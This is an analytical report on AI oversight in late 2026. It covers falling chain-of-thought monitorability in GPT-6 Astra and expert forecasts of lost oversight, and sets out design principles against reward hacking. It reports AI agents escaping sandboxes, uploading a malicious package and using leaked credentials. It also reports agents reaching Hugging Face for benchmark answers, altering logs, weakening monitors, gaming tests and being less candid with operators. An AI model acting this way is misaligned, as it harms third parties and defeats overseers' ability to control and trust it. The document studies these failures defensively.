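OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has nearly 30 pages on monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the main finding, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so its shorter outputs don't fully explain the decrease.

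Several researchers were alarmed, and they disagreed with OpenAI about the cause. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* recounts an earlier report by The Information that OpenAI used a new technique that improved Astra's performance but may have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes that report. It says that Astra's thinking hasn't moved into a hidden layer, and that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, though OpenAI didn't intend this.

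The cause matters for future monitoring. The trade publication Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that scaling up opaque recurrence, in which a model carries a hidden state from one token to the next, could entirely destroy the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's reply is consistent with its chief scientist's earlier statement that serial depth has no more than doubled since GPT-4, but outsiders can't check this for Astra without details of the architecture.

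OpenAI also points to Astra's better behaviour. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on an earlier incident in which one of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Forkast adds that monitors reading only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol.

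Good behaviour in tests doesn't make up for weaker monitoring, because researchers use a model's reasoning to judge whether the good behaviour is genuine. A model might stay within its limits because it accepts them or because it suspects a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that Astra recognised it was being evaluated. The less a model writes out its reasoning, the harder it is to tell whether such a suspicion affected what it did.

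OpenAI says that in tests, Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but mostly when researchers had instructed it to. OpenAI hasn't seen Astra hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference is reasonable for crude codes, but a very good code would look like ordinary text, so not finding one is weak evidence that Astra isn't using one.

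Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to measure and publish monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice has developers file these measurements with its AI Office. OpenAI did publish its measurements, and much of the debate depends on them.

### What experts expected

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues predicted some of this decline in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, and concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

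Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026) describes more than twenty ways oversight could be lost. Written reasoning is currently the most informative source for a monitor, but it is under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone gives a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious. Models could undermine audits by recognising tests, and they might begin to store memories as numbers that people can't read. Methods that examine a model's internal activations are promising but too immature to compensate if other methods fail.

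The study rates each pathway by how badly it would damage oversight and how likely it is to do so before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely", for example, means a 55–75% chance. The ratings are the research team's own judgements, informed by interviews with 25 experts, rather than a poll of those experts. The experts don't necessarily endorse the recommendations.

The long list of pathways makes the overall conclusion more convincing, but how much more depends on whether the pathways are independent. If twenty independent pathways each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 88%. If they all depend on the same cause, that chance could be as low as 10%. Many of the pathways in the study share a cause, more capable models, so counting them overstates the case somewhat.

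The experts disagreed on several questions that would change the forecast. One was whether architectures that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. If they do, much of the research on written reasoning will stop being useful. Another was how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter. If models do develop such concepts, a monitor might read all of a model's reasoning and still not understand it.

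The experts also disagreed about whether honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. Someone might doubt that they do because Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when a prompt mentions measurement. Finally, the experts disagreed about training models to be more honest or to report their own misbehaviour. Many thought this could become central to oversight with enough effort. The worry is that a model could learn to be forthcoming in training but behave differently once deployed, the same problem that targeted controls face.

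Taylor personally thought in May that oversight was "pretty decent", though "not great, not terrible". By December his team was reporting that some properties had weakened faster than it had expected. This gives the forecast limited support, because the same institute made the prediction, chose what to measure and judged the result.

### Incidents without concealment

Monitoring can fail even when a model hides nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

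Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness, meaning the models kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal actions or evade oversight in any of the four cases.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model's reasoning during the incident generally described the internet as a simulation, and it clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

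Anthropic then replayed the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, this evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, about the same share as without the new evidence, so what it wrote about its situation was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

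Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the incidents.

| Safeguard | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
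| New offline monitors that read reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The last monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, even though its plan to upload malicious code was there to read. The monitors were new, so the model couldn't have adapted to them in particular. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the models had attacked real targets because the models believed they were in a simulation, and the staff later regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

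"No concealment" also doesn't fully describe Mythos 5. When Anthropic asked the model a follow-up question about possible harm, it acknowledged the harm about 13% of the time, and 27% when told that its operators wouldn't see the answer. Anthropic considers this a small effect, but it suggests that the model was less candid with people who could stop it.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own tests in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. The incident isn't among the four cases, and Anthropic hasn't yet assessed it, so Anthropic's finding about concealment doesn't cover it.

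凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent when they did this, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. A reasoning monitor is well suited to this kind of misbehaviour because the plan appears in the text, even though the target is the monitoring itself.

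### Capability or adaptation

A model can become harder to monitor simply because it has become more capable, even if no monitor ever influenced its training. Adaptation, by contrast, requires the control to have changed the model's behaviour, either through training or because the model knows about the control.

The rise in unwritten reasoning seems to come mainly from models becoming more capable. OpenAI found that it follows from better text prediction, which a base model learns before anyone rewards or penalises its reasoning. Pressure to keep reasoning short could explain why a model writes less, but it wouldn't by itself enable the model to solve a 40-minute problem without writing.

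Control over the reasoning is also a capability, and the tests measure it by instructing the model to exercise it. A model that can omit a topic on request has the ability it would need to adapt to a monitor, but the tests don't show that it has adapted to one. The same limitation applies to most of OpenAI's results on Astra evading monitors.

The best evidence that frontier models adapt to monitoring comes from changing only what a model knows. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. A difference in capability can't explain this, because the model was the same in both conditions. The missing text may have been harmless, so this is evidence that models respond to monitors, not that they hide misbehaviour from them. Models may also respond without being told about a monitor. In one of the UK institute's pre-release tests,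 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Training taught the small models in the earlier experiments to evade monitors, but there is much less evidence that it has done so in frontier models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear loss of monitorability from accidentally grading models' reasoning during training. This doesn't exclude slower effects, such as those of developers repeatedly patching only the hacks that a monitor finds.

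For now, capability explains more of the measured decline than adaptation does. Developers can avoid one cause of adaptation by never scoring a model's reasoning, but their monitors will probably still become less informative as base models improve.

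## Design principles and their support

Developers need safeguards that still work when a monitor misses something. The experiments and human cases support seven design principles, some much better than others.

### Repair the flaw before penalising its signs

Fixing a flaw removes what a model gains by exploiting it, whether or not anybody notices the exploitation, and gives the model no reason to hide anything. Penalizing the exploitation reduces that gain only when somebody notices it.

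Developers of large models now make such repairs routinely. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model partly on software tasks, and it tested each code change in a separate environment so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests. It also deleted later repository history, which could contain the solution. For command-line tasks, Reflection at first ran the scoring program in the same environment as the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this "was generally not robust to reward hacking", so the company separated the two. It also had an adversarial model try to earn full reward with wrong solutions, and discarded every command-line task that this model hacked.

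*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar routine. The developers cut off network access so the model couldn't download a published fix. They then had a "hack agent" look for remaining leaks, repaired what it found, and repeated this until it found no more. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) also describes blocking certain actions while the model works. The developers wrote the blocking rules from hacks they had already seen, so the rules may miss new ones.

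None of these developers report a comparison with a copy trained without the repairs, so nobody can tell how much hacking the repairs prevented. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring prevention. They collected 456 hand-labelled runs by AI agents on three public benchmarks and worked out what each of six standard isolation measures would have prevented. Running the scoring program in a separate environment removed most openings for four kinds of hacking, including reading hidden answers and altering trusted files. This measure also takes little compute, because no model has to judge anything.

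Two kinds of flaw in scoring programs remained exploitable despite every isolation measure. Some programs treat an error as a pass, and others apply a test that is too weak for the task. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It submitted a file that switched off part of Lean's own proof checking, and the isolated scoring program rebuilt the project as instructed and gave full marks. In another task, an agent found the hidden answers in a public repository, rewrote them in the required format, and received the same score as an honest run.

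The main weakness of this principle is that developers can repair only the flaws that somebody finds. When a hack agent finds no exploits, there may be none left, or the agent may not be good enough to find them. Repairs also take engineering time and reduce the number of usable tasks. But even an incomplete repair leaves less for the other safeguards to catch.

### Make honest work pay

A simple inequality shows what a developer can change. Suppose a hack always passes the tests and earns one point, while honest work passes a share q of the time. A monitor flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P points. Honest work then earns more on average if

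(r − f) × P > 1 − q

For example, if a flag subtracts one point and honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the monitor has to flag hacks just over 10 percentage points more often than honest work. A larger penalty also helps, but only against hacks that the monitor can tell apart from honest work. If a hack looks just like honest work, the monitor flags both equally often (r = f), and no penalty is large enough. Raising q, the success rate of honest work, still reduces that hack's advantage.

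The camera trial in Rajasthan is encouraging because teachers earned more for each extra day they worked. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, adding easier programming problems raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Fewer runs ended in hacking, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. The trained models also solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

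Developers can also raise q by removing unfair tests. Reflection had a model look for correct solutions that the tests would reject, and discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve in several attempts.

However, easy tasks teach a model little. Reflection also removed software tasks that a reference model already solved reliably. Developers who want a more capable model need tasks on which honest work often fails, and those are the tasks where cheating has the biggest advantage. Easier tasks also made the results slightly worse when the researchers used an activation probe to discourage invented facts in biographies. A denser reward on the programming task gave no clear results. The direction of the effect is well supported in theory, but most of the direct evidence comes from one small model.

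### Penalise only what a check can detect exactly

In the number-puzzle experiments, a penalty for every kind of hack kept hacking low, while a penalty for only one kind led the model to switch to another. Strictly applied, the principle of penalising only what can be checked exactly rules out any penalty that relies on a language model's judgement, including judgement of written reasoning. This is a serious limitation, because many failures, such as flattery or a misleading summary, have no exact check.

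Good evidence also suggests that the strict version goes too far. The penalties that worked in medical chat and biography writing relied on inexact judges. The researchers made these penalties effective by using a more capable judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier tasks. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes also worked well. An inexact detector can therefore be good enough if the model can't learn to predict the detector's mistakes.

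Real judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. When a language model judge penalised hacking on the programming task, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each habit was very weakly linked to the judge's errors, so neither alone explains much of the evasion.

A reasonable compromise is to apply inexact penalties only to outputs, and only while hidden tests count the real failures. Reflection used an inexact penalty in this limited way. After a software solution passed the isolated tests, a model checked it for signs of hacking, and any confirmed hack received no reward. The isolation prevented most hacks, so the model had fewer to catch. The case against applying inexact penalties to written reasoning is stronger, because they can also destroy evidence that other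 safeguards need.

### Keep some checks out of training

A check used to guide development eventually stops being an unbiased measure of the result. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which one AI agent improves another, therefore uses separate tasks for the two purposes. The agent can request scores on the validation tasks and use them to guide its next changes. Once it has chosen a final version, a separate service scores that version on the test tasks only once and returns no feedback.

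Developers can't train on the tasks in a held-out test, and they have to replace the test once it has influenced enough decisions. A hidden test that checks results is more valuable than a spare language model judge, which may miss the same failures as the judge used in training.

But a check is pointless if nobody acts on it. If a model fails its final test and the developer changes the training recipe and tries again, the test has started to shape the model. Some of this influence is unavoidable, and keeping a monitor out of the reward isn't enough to prevent it.

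### Selection by choosing between training runs

Suppose a developer never uses a monitor in training but picks the run with the fewest alerts. Each run ends in one of three ways, and the monitor checks 1,000 programs from each:

| Result of the run | Chance | Programs hacked | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| Hacks openly | 45% | 600 | 480 |
| Hides its hacks | 5% | 600 | 12 |

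The developer will pick a run that hides its hacks whenever there is one. The next table shows the chance of ending up with each kind of hacking model.

| Runs compared | Hacks openly | Hides its hacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 64% | 64% |

Comparing four runs nearly eliminates open hacking, but with 14 or more, the developer would do better to pick a run at random. Zhou and Tao's experiment contained a real example, in which the run with the lowest average readout for one monitor hacked most.

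These choices can add up over several generations of models. If a developer picks the best of four options ten times and each choice carries over to the next model, the result can be as selective as picking the best of about a million combinations. It will usually be far less selective, because many choices don't carry over and developers also consider cost and performance. Training is still much faster, since Beam's reinforcement learning run alone generated over 100 million attempts.

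Developers can slow this process by using hidden tests to choose between runs and by recording every decision that a monitor's readout influenced. They can also respond to an alert by fixing the flaw that caused it instead of dropping the run. Over many rounds, though, even these fixes favour hacks that the monitor doesn't detect.

### Judge a control by behaviour, not by its readout

A small audit can often show whether a low alert count reflects few failures or many missed ones. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 4 of 1,000 programs after the model is trained against it. The model may have hardcoded 5 programs or 100. A reviewer who checks 30 of the unflagged programs at random has about a 3% chance of finding a hardcoded one if the model hardcoded 5, and about a 95% chance if it hardcoded 100.

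This principle has the most consistent support, including Chicago's supervised retests and Zhou and Tao's runs, in which the typical readout was zero whether hacking was light or heavy. The rarer the failure, the more sessions a reviewer has to check. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contains sabotage, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding any.

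Some failures, such as deliberate underperformance, have no behavioural check, so the written reasoning may be the best evidence available. Developers can plant known examples of misbehaviour and measure how many the monitor catches, but a model's own misbehaviour may look different. They should therefore not take a low number of alerts as proof that the model is behaving well, even though this may be uncomfortable for a company that wants to release it.

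### Test controls under the pressure they will face

A monitor's accuracy on saved examples can be a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. In the biography task, an activation probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack. One remedy is to train a copy of the model against the control and use hidden tests to count the control's failures. This requires at least one training run, and usually several because results vary so much between seeds.

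Even a test of this kind can make a control look more effective than it is. In the programming task, the researchers trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, and the model's internal activations didn't shift to evade the probe. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data. But in those runs the activations shifted about as much as they had with a probe trained on unrelated data, so the model was learning to evade the probe even though hacking hadn't risen.

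In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which one of its models had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. Replays are an easy way to check that a safeguard handles known failures, but they don't show what a model would do after being trained against that safeguard.

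OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment. This tests the safeguards realistically, since the attackers are as capable as the models the environment has to contain. The results are weaker evidence that the environment would contain the next model, which may be more capable, and their value depends on the attacking models really trying.

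### Track monitorability as a property that can be lost

A monitor that works on one model may fail on the next, even if nobody has trained against it. OpenAI therefore assesses monitorability during training and again before release. Strong evidence shows that monitorability can fall, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but there is much less evidence that tracking it improves safety. OpenAI measured the fall and still released the model. Tracking would be more useful if developers decided in advance what score would stop a release and what would replace the monitor.

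Committing to a minimum monitorability score could be expensive. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that developers might eventually have to run smaller models for longer, which it called a "monitorability tax". A minimum score would also turn the measure into a target. Developers might then prefer training methods that make models discuss harmless hints more openly without making serious misbehaviour any easier to detect. And as models behave better, tests that need examples of misbehaviour have less to measure. Regularly changing the tests and having outsiders run some of them would help keep developers from training for the score, but would not fix the shortage of misbehaviour to test on.

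### Layers that fail for different reasons

No single safeguard is reliable enough alone, so developers combine several. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hacks. The share that both miss depends on how far their errors overlap:

missed by both = 1% + 9% × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If their errors are independent, ρ = 0 and 1% of hacks escape both monitors. If they miss exactly the same hacks, ρ = 1 and the second monitor adds nothing, so 10% escape. At ρ = 0.5, 5.5% escape.

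Adding more monitors of the same kind may not help. Suppose 5% of hacks leave no trace in the reasoning, and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. Two monitors together miss about 5.2% of all hacks, and ten still miss 5%. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable work, together they can flag up to 10%.

Layering monitors gives less protection when they are part of the training reward. In the earlier illustration with visible and hidden cheating, hidden cheating overtook honest work at a total selection of 13.4. If a second monitor caught nine-tenths of the hidden cheating from the start, the rest would still overtake honest work at about 18, because training would favour whatever both monitors missed.

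OpenAI combines alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with human response. These four layers are more likely to fail for different reasons than four monitors reading the same text. But layers that seem separate can still share a weakness. In the July 2026 incident that reached Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through that service, according to 日本時事新聞.

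In a second incident, a later layer caught what an earlier one missed. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two independent network blocks and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function.

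### Does detection without training leave the problem in place?

One objection to detecting misbehaviour without training against it is that the model still misbehaves. Whether training would be better depends on what the developer does after detection. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its attempts and the monitor misses a tenth of those hacks, so 1% of all attempts are undetected hacks. After training against the monitor, the model hacks in only 2% of attempts, but the monitor misses nine-tenths of those hacks, so 1.8% of all attempts are undetected hacks. Training has made things worse if the developer blocks every detected hack, because more hacks now get through, but it has cut harmful attempts by four-fifths if the developer only logs what the monitor detects.

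A developer can also avoid teaching the behaviour. *IQuest-Q1* describes excluding confirmed hacks from the training data, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports better alignment after adding examples meant to discourage hacking at an earlier stage of training. Excluding flagged attempts still selects for hacks that the monitor misses, because those stay in the data. In the programming experiments, exclusion stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade probes, but the model still exploited the probes' existing blind spots. This method brought no benefit with language model judges.

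Another reply is that visible misbehaviour is useful evidence. It can lead a developer to the flaw that rewarded it, and it gives them a reason to delay release. This reply works only if developers act on the evidence, so a company that sees its model cheat and releases it without fixing anything has no good answer to the objection.

### Safety cases, outside assessors and accountability

OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use is riskier in one respect, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

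OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such rigour is harder for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case could put several of the principles into practice, for example by requiring evidence that a monitor still catches hacks after training, and not just a low alert count. It could also become paperwork that a company writes to justify a decision it has already made.

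Outside assessors can test such claims, but until recently they mostly examined finished models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside assessors also needed the company's permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, but its communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

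In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will also study whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and reward hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing monitors missed. Goodfire will examine models' internals and help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Because Goodfire's findings feed straight back into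 development, they can't also serve as a held-out check, though the work may well make the models safer.

The terms limit what outsiders can establish. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can explain how such removals limit their conclusions. Assessors can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

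The audit reform in Gujarat suggests another weakness, which is that OpenAI chose its own assessors. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when factories could no longer choose them. The reform also included random repeat measurements, which have no obvious equivalent in OpenAI's case.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not trade scrutability for capability. They cite incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Their argument gives developers a reason to keep reasoning readable even where doing so prevents no harm, since investigators need to find out afterwards what a model did and why. Readable reasoning is still not a reliable account of this, as Anthropic's staff found when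 they relied on their models' stated beliefs.
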